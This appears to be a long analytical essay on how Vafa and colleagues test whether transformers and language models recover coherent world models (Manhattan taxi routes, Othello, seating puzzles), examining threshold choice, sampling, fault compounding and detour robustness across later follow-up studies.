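The top-k figures are consistent with the misfit described above. Recall for the random-walk model is highest at k = 2, the median number of legal directions. Vafa and colleagues do not report what the true map would score under top-k, so we cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from the model rather than the rule.

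### Does any setting rescue a model?

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the results are "stable", since every model has an incoherent world model at every value of ε. This is literally true, because no model has perfect scores in any row of the table. None of the settings they tried therefore meets the standard that Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues set in 2020, under which one working ε is enough. The ranking is also fairly stable. The random-walk model has the highest compression score under nine of the ten rules and ties for the highest under the tenth.

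The conclusion is well supported for the shortest-path models. Their distinction recall does not exceed 0.34 under any rule, and the settings that improve their compression make them fail to distinguish most states.

Any trained model can be expected to fall short of perfect recovery, but the random-walk model's measured shortfall depends heavily on ε. The paper's main text states that the model fails to compress histories for half the states. At ε = 0.1 it fails for 84% of them, and at ε = 0.0001 for 21%, with only a small loss of recall. Top-p with p = 0.999 gives a failure rate of 27% with no loss of recall. An untested ε between 0.0001 and 0.000001 might do better. *World Modeling in Transformers*, a mechanistic study of the same model, reports a "highly faithful internal map", which is easier to reconcile with a failure rate of 21% than with one of 84%.

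Still, 21% is not small, and the failures that remain at ε = 0.0001 may be the more serious ones. To fail at that setting, the model has to generate a turn after one history and give it a probability of 0.0001 or less after the other. A model mostly generates turns that it gives a fair amount of probability, so the two probabilities will often differ by a large factor. At ε = 0.01, a much smaller difference can cause a failure.

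### Probabilities close to the threshold

Suppose a model gives a left turn a probability of 0.0101 after one route and 0.0099 after another route to the same state. The probabilities differ by only 0.0002, but at ε = 0.01 the model accepts the turn after the first route and rejects it after the second. This counts as a full disagreement, so the pair's compression score is 0. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.02, the model would accept the turn after both routes, and the tests would detect no difference despite the much larger gap.

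The second result is intended, because recovery concerns which continuations are possible, and a model may prefer some legal turns to others without being wrong about the map. One can object that such a large change in preference between two histories of the same state is itself a sign of fragmentation, but that is an objection to the definition of recovery, not to the threshold. The first result cannot be defended this way, because nothing about the street map makes 0.0101 and 0.0099 qualitatively different.

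Even rare near-threshold disagreements can greatly lower a model's compression score, because the test compares many tokens for each pair of histories. In the Manhattan experiments, Vafa and colleagues draw 30 complete continuations per pair. If these average 50 tokens, each pair involves 1,500 comparisons. Suppose each comparison independently has a one in 2,000 chance of producing a disagreement. Then only 47% of pairs would have no disagreements and pass, which is about the score that the random-walk model gets at ε = 0.01. The real comparisons are not independent, and the calculation doesn't establish that near-threshold cases caused the model's failures. But it does show that a model can score near one half even if its accepted tokens agree more than 99.9% of the time.

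It also helps explain how the same model can have perfect recall. The distinction test builds the true boundary from continuations of at most five turns, so rare disagreements have far fewer chances to appear.

A tester can find out how much near-threshold cases matter by recording both probabilities whenever a pair fails. If most failures look like 0.0101 against 0.0099, they are mainly caused by the threshold rule, but if most look like 0.4 against 0.00001, the model does treat the two histories differently. The tester could also require a margin, so that a pair fails only if a token has a probability above 0.01 after one history and below, say, 0.001 after the other. This would ignore small differences around the threshold, but the tester would have to choose a second number.

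### The objection that the threshold is ad hoc

Balogh and Jelasity criticize the tests for needing an "ad hoc probability threshold parameter" to define what a model generates, and they call such parameters sensitive. The table shows this sensitivity, at least for the random-walk model. They instead define soundness using a *decoding policy*, a rule that picks one next token after each history, such as the most probable token. A model is sound if the policy never picks an illegal token after a legal history. This definition needs no ε, and their adversarial chess games are based on it.

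Always picking the most probable token avoids the threshold, but it is the same as top-k acceptance with k = 1. The policy is therefore also a choice of rule, though a natural one if people will use the model that way. Since it allows only one continuation after each history, it gives no information about the other continuations that are possible under the model. The model from the first section that always repeats the previous column is perfectly sound by this definition. Soundness is worth measuring, but it doesn't replace a comparison of what may follow two histories.

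A better reply to the objection is to report the scores as a curve over ε instead of choosing one value. Recall needs only one pass over the continuations, in which the tester records the lowest token probability in each true boundary continuation after each history. If this minimum is 0.3 after the first history and 0.002 after the second, the continuation counts towards recall at every ε from 0.002 up to 0.3. The compression test takes more work because the threshold also limits which continuations the tester draws.

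Plotting compression against recall makes it easy to distinguish models that might look alike at a single threshold. The uniform model has a compression of 1 and a recall of 0 for every ε. A model that separates legal from illegal tokens by a wide margin scores 1 on both over a wide range of ε. The random-walk model's (compression, recall) moves from (0.16, 1.00) through (0.46, 1.00) and (0.79, 0.97) to (0.99, 0.11). It comes fairly close to the ideal corner without reaching it. This isn't clear from the main result or from the statement that every setting shows incoherence.

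A curve matters most for comparing two models, because the same ε can be strict for one and lenient for the other. For example, *temperature* is a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities without changing their order. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives the illegal one a probability of 0.0001, doubling the temperature raises that probability to 0.0099, just below the threshold for acceptance at ε = 0.01.

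One could instead choose a separate ε for each model so that the accepted tokens have the same total probability on average. Khanbayov and Kurban match sampling rules this way, but they find that matched rules can still diverge on most generated texts, because equal averages allow large differences at individual steps. Matching therefore does not fully replace the curve. The later paper *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* keeps the original default of ε = 0.01 to compare training methods on the Manhattan routes. A training method could change the scores at that one value merely by sharpening or flattening a model's probabilities, so a gain there is more convincing if it also appears at 0.1 and 0.0001.

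## Sampling states, histories and continuations

Listing every continuation was easy in the small game, but it is impossible on the Manhattan map. The map has 9,846 streets leaving 4,580 intersections, so a typical corner has about 46 legal continuations of five turns and roughly 10¹⁶ of fifty turns. Vafa and colleagues therefore estimate their scores from samples. What they choose to sample affects both how high the scores are and what they measure.

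### The procedure on the map

One trial of the compression test has five steps:

1. Draw a state at random from all combinations of a current intersection and a destination.
2. Draw a history length at random, from the lengths that still allow the ride to reach its destination in fewer than 100 moves.
3. Take two different random walks of that length backwards along the streets from the current intersection. Read forwards, each walk is a history that ends in the chosen state.
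4. Let the model generate 30 complete continuations after the first history, using only tokens with a probability above 0.01.
5. Check whether every token in these continuations also has a probability above 0.01 after the second history. The pair scores 1 if they all do and 0 otherwise.

The tester averages over pairs of histories to get a score for each state, and then over states. The distinction test takes four steps:

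1. Draw two different states at random, and a history for each as before.
2. List all continuations of up to k = 5 tokens, and keep those in the true boundary of the first state against the second.
3. Check each of these after both histories. Recall is the share that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
4. Let the model generate 30 continuations after the first history. If the model rejects one after the second history, cut it off right after the first rejected token. Precision is the share of these shortened continuations that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second.

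Walking backwards guarantees that both histories end at the intended corner. A forward walk from a random origin would end there only about once in 4,580 attempts. The two backward walks usually finish in different places, so the histories tend to differ in their origins as well as their turns.

The paper's main text says that histories, too, must have a probability above the threshold for every token, but the appendix describing the procedure doesn't mention this. Such a filter would discard many backward walks for the shortest-path models, which assign low probability to indirect routes. The code seems to discard some draws, since *World Modeling in Transformers* reran the original benchmark on the random-walk model and got 1,936 scored pairs from 2,500 attempts.

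### Equal lengths and distant destinations

Vafa and colleagues don't explain why the two histories have the same length, but there is a good reason. Every training ride has fewer than 100 turns. After 95 turns a ride must be nearly over, so it never turns away from a destination four blocks ahead, whereas after ten turns it may well do so. A model that had learned the training rides perfectly would therefore accept different continuations after 95 turns than after ten, and the test would count this as fragmentation. Equal lengths avoid this problem, but they also mean that the test never compares a short route to a corner with a long one, so it cannot detect a model that splits a state by the number of turns taken to reach it.

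The 100-move limit also makes histories shorter when the destination is farther away. In 146 pairs that *World Modeling in Transformers* examined, the median history had 29 moves when the destination was 21 to 40 moves away, but 9.5 when it was more than 60 moves away.

Many of the sampled states are rare in training. In 83 of those 146 pairs, the destination was more than 40 moves away, while rides in the random-walk training data typically start 9 moves from theirs. Uniform sampling gives every state equal weight, which fits the definition of recovery because it makes no exception for rare states. But the score then mostly reflects states that training rides seldom visit, and scores fall steeply as the destination gets farther away. Sampling states from actual rides would probably produce a higher score for the same model.

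The rerun also let each sequence grow to 128 tokens, which is longer than any training ride. Some checks therefore fall at positions the model was never trained on.

### The procedure in Othello

Walking backwards is impractical in Othello, because a board does not show which disks the last move flipped. The tester has to wait for games to meet by chance:

1. Simulate 1,000 games of random legal moves, and list the boards that at least two different games reach.
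2. Draw a board from this list, with two different histories that lead to it.
3. Let the model generate 30 continuations to the end of the game after the first history, and check every move after the second.

To test distinction, the tester draws two different boards from games of the same length. Listing the true boundary takes a lot of computation because there are so many legal moves, so the tester estimates it from 30 random legal games that continue from the first board. The tester draws 30 samples from the model in the same way as for the map.

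The compression test needs no rule about equal lengths here. Every move adds one disk, so two histories that lead to the same board always have the same number of moves.

Requiring two sampled games to reach the same board restricts the test to early positions. Othello has 8,200 legal openings of six moves and about 390,000 of eight, so 1,000 random games soon diverge and almost never reach the same board again. The test therefore barely measures whether a model merges two histories of a middle-game board. The continuations do cover the middle game, because they run to the end of the game and the model has to treat two openings alike for about fifty more moves.

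### Why the sampled compression score is an upper bound

If the model accepts after the second history everything it accepts after the first, no sample can make the pair fail. If it doesn't, 30 continuations may still miss the difference. The result for each pair is therefore either correct or too generous. (A particular run can still come out too low if it happens to draw difficult states, but with a standard error of 0.02 for the random-walk model, this effect is small.)

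The test is more lenient when the model rarely generates a continuation that reveals the difference. If one draw in ten reveals it, 30 draws will reveal it 96% of the time. That falls to 26% at one in a hundred and 3% at one in a thousand. The bound is looser for the seating puzzles, where the tester tries only five statements per state, about half of them drawn from the legal ones.

The estimate of distinction precision can err in either direction, because the boundary continuations that the sample misses may be true or false. It also gives more weight to continuations that the model generates often, whereas the definition counts every boundary continuation equally.

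Checking in only one direction takes half as much computation as checking both, but it too makes the compression test more lenient. Since the order of the two histories is random, a model that passes half its pairs in one direction should pass about half in the other. But the share that passes in both directions could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and would be 25% if the two results were independent. They are probably correlated, because two histories that the model treats very differently are likely to fail both ways. The random-walk model's two-way score would then be between 0.25 and its reported 0.50.

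### How small faults compound

The earlier estimate, that one disagreement in 2,000 comparisons would cut the compression score to 47%, is one case of a general formula. The formula is a rough approximation and does not come from the paper. If each token independently has a chance r of failing the check after the second history, a pair with M continuations of T tokens each passes with probability:

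(1 − r)^(MT) ≈ e^(−rMT)

The table gives this probability for M = 30 and three lengths of continuation.

| Fault rate r | T = 5 | T = 50 | T = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With continuations of 50 tokens, the score clearly separates agreement on 99.9% of tokens from agreement on 99.99%, although almost any per-token measure would rate both as nearly perfect. This is useful for comparing good models, but readers can easily misread a score of 0.22 as meaning that the model is inconsistent most of the time.

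The formula can also be used to estimate the fault rate from the score, as r ≈ −ln(score) / MT. At T = 50, the random-walk model's score of 0.50 corresponds to about one fault in 2,200 tokens. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller transformers for six passes over the random walks, instead of the original model's one. They report a compression score of 0.65 with ordinary training and 0.71 with a method that also trains the model to predict its own next internal state. If their continuations were about as long, the second method produced roughly six fewer faults per 100,000 tokens.

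The formula's weak point is its assumption that faults are independent. Vafa and colleagues varied the number of continuations for the shortest-path model and got compression scores of 0.14 with 10, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. If faults were independent, the score would fall from 0.14 to about 0.02 with 20 continuations and 0.003 with 30. The standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04 are too small to explain the difference.

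The faults must be concentrated in certain pairs. Most pairs disagree so much that ten continuations show it, and most of the others agree on nearly everything the model generates. When fault rates vary, the average score is higher than the formula gives for the average rate, because the pairs with few faults keep passing. The rates worked out above are therefore best read as lower limits on a model's average fault rate.

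Vafa and colleagues conclude that the number of samples makes little difference. Their figures support this for the shortest-path model, but its score was already too close to zero to fall much. They do not report the same comparison for the random-walk model. If its faults were independent, its score of 0.50 would rise to 0.79 with 10 continuations and fall to 0.25 with 60. If they were heavily concentrated, the score would hardly change. A tester could easily find out which applies by recording how many of the 30 continuations fail for each pair, since failing on one is very different from failing on 25.

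The random-walk model's compression score is 100% when the tester checks only one token per continuation, but 50% when the continuations run to the end of the ride. This supports the argument from the Myhill–Nerode theorem that single steps reveal too little. But part of the drop would occur even if faults were no more common later in the ride, because the tester checks more tokens. At one fault in 2,200 tokens, the formula gives 0.99 for 30 single tokens. Those 30 tokens amount to fewer than 30 separate checks, because most corners have only about two legal turns and the draws repeat them.

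When *World Modeling in Transformers* moved the destination farther away, the median continuation grew from 17 to 85 moves and the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. Longer continuations have more moves to check, but that cannot explain the whole drop. If the fault rate per move had stayed the same, making continuations five times as long would have lowered the score only to about 0.92, so faults must also have become more frequent.

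Scores depend so much on these settings that they are hard to compare across papers, even when the definition is the same. *World Modeling in Transformers* ran the original code on the transformers that Teoh and colleagues released. It reports 0.523 for the ordinary transformer and 0.556 for the one trained with the new method, while Teoh and colleagues report 0.65 and 0.71 for what appear to be the same models. The gain from the new method is therefore 0.03 rather than 0.06. Neither paper explains the difference. More distant destinations or longer continuations could produce a gap of this size, but so could a change in the released models.

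Compounding barely affects distinction recall. At a fault rate of one in 1,000 tokens, only about 0.5% of five-token continuations would contain a fault, and each fault would affect only the continuation it occurs in.

### Random pairs are mostly easy pairs

The distinction test on the map averages over 1,000 pairs of states drawn at random. About one pair in 4,580 shares a destination, and about the same proportion shares an intersection. A sample of 1,000 has an 80% chance of containing no pair with the same destination, and on average it contains less than one pair at adjacent intersections. The sample therefore has almost no near neighbours, the states one would most expect a model to confuse.

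A single turn is also enough to distinguish most random pairs. *World Modeling in Transformers* groups the intersections by their legal next turns. There are 104 groups, and the largest contains 9.6% of the intersections. The chance that two random intersections fall in the same group is at most the largest group's share, so at least 90% of random pairs differ in their legal next turns. For each of these pairs, the boundary contains a continuation of length one in at least one direction.

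This may be why Vafa and colleagues find that their results hardly change when k is 5 or more. It also means that the distinction test, as they ran it, is closer to a check of the next few turns than its definition suggests. The definition was meant for pairs like the two Connect-4 boards that allow the same next moves and differ only after four moves, but such pairs are a small minority of the sample.

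The choice of k = 5 has a further effect, which is easy to overlook. Two states at the same corner with different destinations allow exactly the same turns, and differ only in where the end marker is legal. Every continuation in their boundary is a complete route to the first destination, followed by the end marker. If the tester looks at only five tokens, the destination has to be within four turns to appear at all, and that holds for at most about 1% of states. The reported recall therefore says almost nothing about whether a model keeps track of where the ride is going. (The history does state the destination at the start, so a model only has to look it up. The current intersection is harder, because the model has to work it out from the turns.)

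An example from the two-column game with ten slots per column shows what near neighbours would add. Suppose a model is exact except that it treats a history leading to (4, 6) as if it had led to (5, 5). When the tester compares (4, 6) with (5, 5), recall is 0 in both orders. Against the distant boards (9, 1) and (1, 9), recall is 15/15 and 21/28 with (4, 6) first, and 0/6 and 8/8 with it second, an average of 0.69. A random sample would thus detect an error with (4, 6), but it would give the model partial credit and would not show which board the model had confused it with.

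A tester could instead draw separate samples for different kinds of pair. One sample might use adjacent corners with the same destination, and another might use corners anywhere on the map with the same legal next turns. The second would be hard for the random-walk model, because *World Modeling in Transformers* finds that the model represents such corners similarly internally. A third sample, of pairs at the same corner with different destinations, would test whether the model keeps track of the destination, which recall currently misses.

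*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* uses groups of this kind to compare hidden states, the vectors a network computes from a history. On a simulated street network with 100 nodes, the average similarity for an ordinarily trained model was 0.22 when two histories shared both position and goal, 0.10 when they shared only the position, 0.09 when they shared only the goal, and 0.03 when they shared neither. Similar vectors need not lead to the same continuations, but the pattern suggests that random pairs are the easiest for a model to distinguish. For its distinction scores on the Manhattan map, however, the paper requires only that the two states differ in node or goal, so the sample of 1,000 can include near neighbours but is not guaranteed to.

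Near-neighbour samples would need longer continuations, because adjacent corners on a regular stretch of the grid may allow the same turns for many blocks, and their boundary could be empty at k = 5. For pairs that differ only in their destination, the tester can skip the enumeration and sample routes to the first destination, since these make up the whole boundary. It would also be better to report each group separately, because a combined average would depend on how many hard pairs the tester included. The random-walk model's recall of 1.00 shows that it distinguishes corners that are mostly far apart and allow different turns. Its recall for adjacent corners with the same destination could be lower, and Vafa and colleagues report no figure for such pairs.

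## What the scores found in trained models

Vafa and colleagues ran the tests on transformers they had trained on Manhattan routes, on two existing Othello models and on eight large language models solving seating puzzles. As an independent check on whether bad scores go with bad behaviour, they also forced each Manhattan and Othello model off its chosen course and counted how often it still finished its route or game legally.

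### Routes through Manhattan

Two of the three datasets use a public record of New York taxi trips between January and March 2014. Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of about 3.4 million trips within Manhattan and constructed the turns in between. For the shortest-path data, they connected each pair of points by the shortest route. For the noisy data, they lengthened every street by a random delay and recomputed the routes under 50 different sets of delays. In the third dataset, the random-walk data, each walk starts at a random intersection and follows random streets for a length drawn between 3 and 100, and its endpoint becomes the destination.

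The training data were 2.9 million shortest-path rides, 31 million noisy ones and 91 million random walks. For each data set, the researchers trained one transformer with 89.3 million parameters and another with 1.5 billion, then kept whichever predicted held-out rides better, which was the small model for shortest paths and the large one for the other two.

All three models look competent by ordinary standards. When they were given a new origin and destination and always took their most probable turn, 96% to 99% of their routes were legal. The shortest-path model's route was the shortest possible 97% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the current intersection from the network's last layer, was right more than 90% of the time for every model.

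| Model | Next-token test | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two shortest-path models do badly on both tests. The random-walk model distinguishes nearly all the sampled states but still fails half of the compression pairs. The standard errors are at most 0.02, so sampling error does not explain the gap between the random-walk model and the other two. The next-token scores are rounded, and no model was perfect.

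The amount of training does not explain the gap. The noisy model processed about 8.4 billion tokens (five passes over 1.7 billion), while the random-walk model, which has the same architecture, processed 4.7 billion in one pass. The greater variety of random walks is a more likely explanation. They reach a corner by many approaches and with many destinations ahead, whereas efficient routes to a given destination reach that corner in only a few ways.

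Vafa and colleagues also found that the shortest-path model's compression score is lower at intersections with more two-way streets. They do not explain why, but it is possibly because these intersections have more exits, and each exit is another turn that the model might accept after one route there and reject after another.

### Redrawing the street map

To make the failures visible, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each model's rides imply. Each model generated 6,400 rides between random pairs of intersections. An algorithm then followed each ride turn by turn, with the intersections fixed at their true positions. If a turn matched a real street, the algorithm added that street to the map. Otherwise, it added a false street, labeled with the compass direction the model had given. It ended that street at the intersection within half a mile that let the longest stretch of the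 remaining ride fit. In the main version, an intersection could have at most four exits.

The procedure favours the model, since it adds a false street only when no real one fits. Even so, the random-walk model's map contains streets labelled northwest that run east, and streets that would have to pass over others. Allowing eight exits per intersection, or streets up to a mile long, did not make the maps coherent.

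Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model with a perfect map could produce such a tangle through occasional errors. They took valid rides and changed the direction of one turn in 20% of them, matching the share of the random-walk model's rides that were invalid (about 20%). The map drawn from these altered rides was much closer to the real one.

This control is less demanding than it looks. After the altered turn, the rest of the ride still follows the real route, so the algorithm can fit the whole ride by joining the intersection to its real neighbour under the wrong label. This puts the false street on top of a real one. In the published pseudocode, each ordered pair of intersections holds only one label, so a later legal ride along that street would restore the correct one. If a model instead makes an illegal turn and then continues as if it were somewhere else, the false street has to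 lead to a place where the remaining turns happen to work, which may be many blocks away.

The control thus rules out isolated errors in writing down a correct route, but the model could still have a correct map and sometimes lose track of its position on it. *World Modeling in Transformers* argues for this explanation with evidence from inside the network.

The same study generated a new set of rides of this kind and separated the types of failure. The random-walk model reached its destination for 81% of the pairs, and only 8.5% of its rides contained an illegal turn. More than half of the failed rides therefore made only legal turns but never arrived, and these add no false streets. If the original 6,400 rides failed at similar rates, the tangle comes from around 540 of them. The control had altered about 1,280 rides, so it contained more errors than the model's rides, but milder ones.

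The random pairs are also harder than most training rides. They lie a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 for the random-walk data. To address this, Vafa and colleagues redrew the maps from 50,000 rides between pairs like those in training. More than 95% of these rides were legal, but the maps still contained impossible streets.

### Detours

The detour test measures whether these results matter to someone using the model for directions. The model receives an origin and destination from the test set and always picks its most probable turn. At each step, with a fixed probability, the tester replaces that turn with another legal one. In a random detour, the replacement is chosen at random. In an adversarial detour, it is the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The tester ensures that the destination remains reachable within the 100-move limit. Each cell below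 gives the share of valid rides, first under random detours and then under adversarial ones.

| Model | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.51 |

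Judging by the standard errors, each figure is based on about 100 rides. The random-walk model can handle detours at half of all steps, while the other two break down when detours occur at one step in ten.

In the 1% column, the shortest-path model's success rates are 0.69 and 0.66, close to the chance that a ride contains no detour at all. Its rides average about 38 turns, so that chance is about 0.99³⁸, or 0.68. The model must therefore have failed on nearly every ride in which the tester changed even one turn. For the noisy model, whose rides average about 52 turns, the same calculation gives 0.59, which lies between its two results.

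One would expect this failure from a model with a compression score of 0.10. After a detour, the taxi is at an ordinary corner with an ordinary destination, and only its route there is unusual. A model that treated all routes to a state alike would continue from that corner as usual, but a fragmented model may have learned what to do there only after the approaches that appear in efficient routes.

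*World Modeling in Transformers* repeated the hardest version of the detour test, with adversarial detours at 75%, on 10,000 pairs. The random-walk model reached its destination and stopped there on 63.6% of rides, somewhat better than the original 51% (standard error 5 percentage points). It made an illegal turn on 25.6% and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. Nearly a third of the failures therefore involved no illegal turn, which shows that detour success depends on finding the destination as well as on knowing the streets.

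### Othello

Vafa and colleagues tested the two published versions of Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of Othello moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, 0.65 for distinction precision and 0.27 for distinction recall. The version trained on synthetic games of random legal moves scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 on the same measures.

An ordinary transformer with ordinary next-token training scored 0.98 on the compression test, so the all-or-nothing rule does not make low scores inevitable. With roughly 1,500 comparisons per pair of openings, that score corresponds to about one disagreement in 74,000 comparisons under the formula for independent faults.

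A score of 0.00 is less informative about how bad a model is. Under the same formula, a rate of one disagreement in 300 comparisons would put the score below 0.01. The rate of disagreement among the championship model's own outputs could be that low or far higher, and the score would hardly differ.

The detour results match the scores. When the tester replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of its games legally under random replacements and 1% under adversarial ones. The synthetic model completed at least 96% of its games legally in every test, even when the tester replaced half of its moves.

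With a 1% chance of replacement at each move, the championship model completed 66% and 70% of games. A game lasts about 60 moves, so about 55% of games would contain no replacement. The model therefore completed perhaps a quarter to a third of the games that did contain one. That is better than the shortest-path model did in Manhattan, though a replacement near the end of a game leaves few moves in which the model can go wrong.

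Without replacements, both versions completed every game legally. This is surprising for the championship model, because about 5% of its top predictions were illegal when Kenneth Li and colleagues tested it on championship games. An Othello model is not given an origin and destination, so if every game began from the standard opening position and the model always took its most probable move, all games without replacements would be identical. Vafa and colleagues do not mention varying the openings, so the perfect score may come from very few distinct games.

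They also write that existing measures show the two versions performing similarly. The versions' top predictions are legal at similar rates, but their error rates differ by a factor of about 500 and rank the versions correctly. The new tests make this difference much more obvious in Othello, and in Manhattan they separate models that the next-token test could not separate at the reported precision.

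### Seating puzzles

The language models' task involved three people and three seats. A history is a list of statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" or "Person B is two seats away from Person C". Its state is the set of arrangements, out of six, that the statements still allow. For instance, placing A in seat 1 and B in seat 2 leads to the same state as placing C in seat 3 and A in seat 1, because both leave the same single arrangement.

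Vafa and colleagues used prompts because they could not get token probabilities from these models. The model writes out its reasoning before answering whether a proposed statement is allowed. It fails the compression test for a state if its answers after the two histories differ on any of the five statements tested. For distinction, the tester samples five statements from the true boundary between two states and measures only recall, because estimating precision would have required too many queries.

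The table gives averages over 100 samples. "Solved" is the share of puzzles that a model solved when the statements determined the whole arrangement. The last column, which is not from the paper, converts each compression score into a per-question disagreement rate, assuming the five questions are independent.

| Model | Solved | Compression | Distinction recall | Implied disagreement per question |
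|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 40% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 29% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 19% |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 27% |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 27% |

The paper is inconsistent about these results. According to the main text, no model has a compression score above 40%, and according to the appendix, none exceeds 0.35, but the table gives Qwen 1.5 (110B) a score of 0.53. Both statements would be correct without that model, so the text may have been written before it was added. The claim that models contradict themselves more than half the time is also true of only seven of the eight models.

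GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed only 21% of the compression states. If its chance of agreeing with itself on one question is a, then a⁵ = 0.21, so a is about 0.73 and it gave different answers to about 27% of the questions. If its mistakes after the two lists were independent, an error rate of 16% per answer would produce this. That rate is high for a puzzle with six arrangements, but much lower than one might guess from the 79% failure rate.

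The contrast with the perfect puzzle score also somewhat overstates the inconsistency, because naming the occupant of a seat when only one arrangement is left is easier than deciding whether a statement fits at least one of several arrangements.

A model that answered by tossing a coin would have a compression score of about 0.03 and a recall of 0.25. All eight models score higher than this on compression, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller Llama 3 score slightly lower on recall. A model can get this combination by giving the same answer too readily regardless of the state, and the uniform model is the extreme case. Qwen 1.5 (110B), by contrast, has the highest compression score and a recall close to the best.

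All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The scores describe that generation and don't support conclusions about language models in general.

### A yardstick for training methods

Teoh and colleagues later used the Manhattan benchmark to compare four ways of training a transformer on the random walks. The first was ordinary next-token prediction. The second, multi-token prediction, also trains the model to predict tokens further ahead, in this case eight beyond the next one. The third, joint multi-token prediction, does the same but gives the model the true intermediate tokens when it predicts a later one. The fourth, their own next-latent prediction, trains the model to predict its next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. This encourages the model to condense everything relevant about a ride into one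 vector, much as an automaton keeps only its current state.

| Training method | Valid rides, new pairs | Compression | Valid rides, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Teoh and colleagues write that their method outperforms the others on every measure, although it ties with multi-token prediction on detours. Multi-token prediction raised detour success from 85% to 95% without changing the compression score. Joint multi-token prediction halved the compression score, yet detour success was 87%. They report no standard errors, so the difference between 85% and 87% may mean nothing. But if compression closely measured robustness, halving the score should have visibly reduced detour success.

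Their measure of how many dimensions the hidden states effectively occupy matches the detour results better. It is 58 for multi-token prediction and 53 for next-latent prediction, the two robust models, compared with 160 and 216 for the other two. With only four models, this match could easily be a coincidence.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* starts with shortest-path data, the harder case. It addresses the risk that a model rewarded for predicting distant tokens will learn shortcuts that ignore the streets in between. Its method pulls the model's prediction of a future hidden state towards both the state the model computes after reading the intermediate turns and its internal representation of the token it has to predict.

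The version that looks eight tokens ahead had higher compression than ordinary training (0.143 against 0.108), about the same distinction recall (0.201 against 0.210) and lower distinction precision (0.285 against 0.357). The drop in precision is the clearest of the three changes, at about 3.5 times its standard error, compared with about two for the gain in compression. The paper defines compression as a share of continuations, but its figures look like all-or-nothing scores. For 1,000 trials with a mean of 0.108, the standard error is largest when every pair scores either 0 or 1, and even then it is no more than 0.010. The reported error is 0.011, which is possible only if some trials dropped out, and nearly every remaining pair must have scored 0 or 1.

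Detour success rose from 0.692 to 0.733, but the test used random detours at only 1% of steps. As in the original experiment, about 68% of rides would contain no detour. Of the rides with a detour, the ordinary model would then have completed roughly 4% and the improved model roughly 16%. This is a real gain if it holds up, but the improved model still fails on most rides with a detour. The 0.733 is also not comparable with the success rates Teoh and colleagues report at a 75% detour rate.

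Across the five models in that comparison, compression and detour success increase almost together, while distinction precision tends to decrease. The differences are small, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it does show that a "better world model" can have less fragmentation and more false boundaries.

### How well the scores predict robustness

Vafa and colleagues treat the match between their scores and the detour results as evidence that the scores are effective. The match is striking, but it involves only three models in Manhattan and two in Othello, and in both cases the models differ mainly in whether they were trained on random or purposeful moves. Training on random moves exposes a model to many unusual histories, which could improve its scores and its detour results independently. These five models therefore cannot show that the scores predict anything beyond this difference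 in training.

*World Modeling in Transformers* gives a better test because it includes measurements of three models trained on random walks. The detours are adversarial and occur at 75% of steps. The smaller models are from Teoh and colleagues. The second column gives the share of rides between distant points with no illegal turns.

| Model | Rides without an illegal turn | Compression | Detour success |
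|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 71.7% | 0.101 | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 74.7% | 0.054 | 0.2% |
| Random walks, original | 91.5% | 0.524 | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller, next-token | 96.7% | 0.523 | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller, next-latent | 97.3% | 0.556 | 78.5% |

The compression scores clearly separate the fragile models from the robust ones, but they are of little use for distinguishing among the robust ones. The original random-walk model and the smaller next-token model have practically the same compression score, yet the smaller model's success rate on detour rides is 14 percentage points higher. The original model's success rate was measured on 1,000 rides. If the smaller model's was too, sampling error cannot explain the gap. The models differ in both size and number of training passes, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these made the smaller one more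 robust.

Neither study reports distinction recall for the smaller models, so it might do better or worse. The original random-walk model already has a recall of 1.00, so the original test cannot show an improvement.

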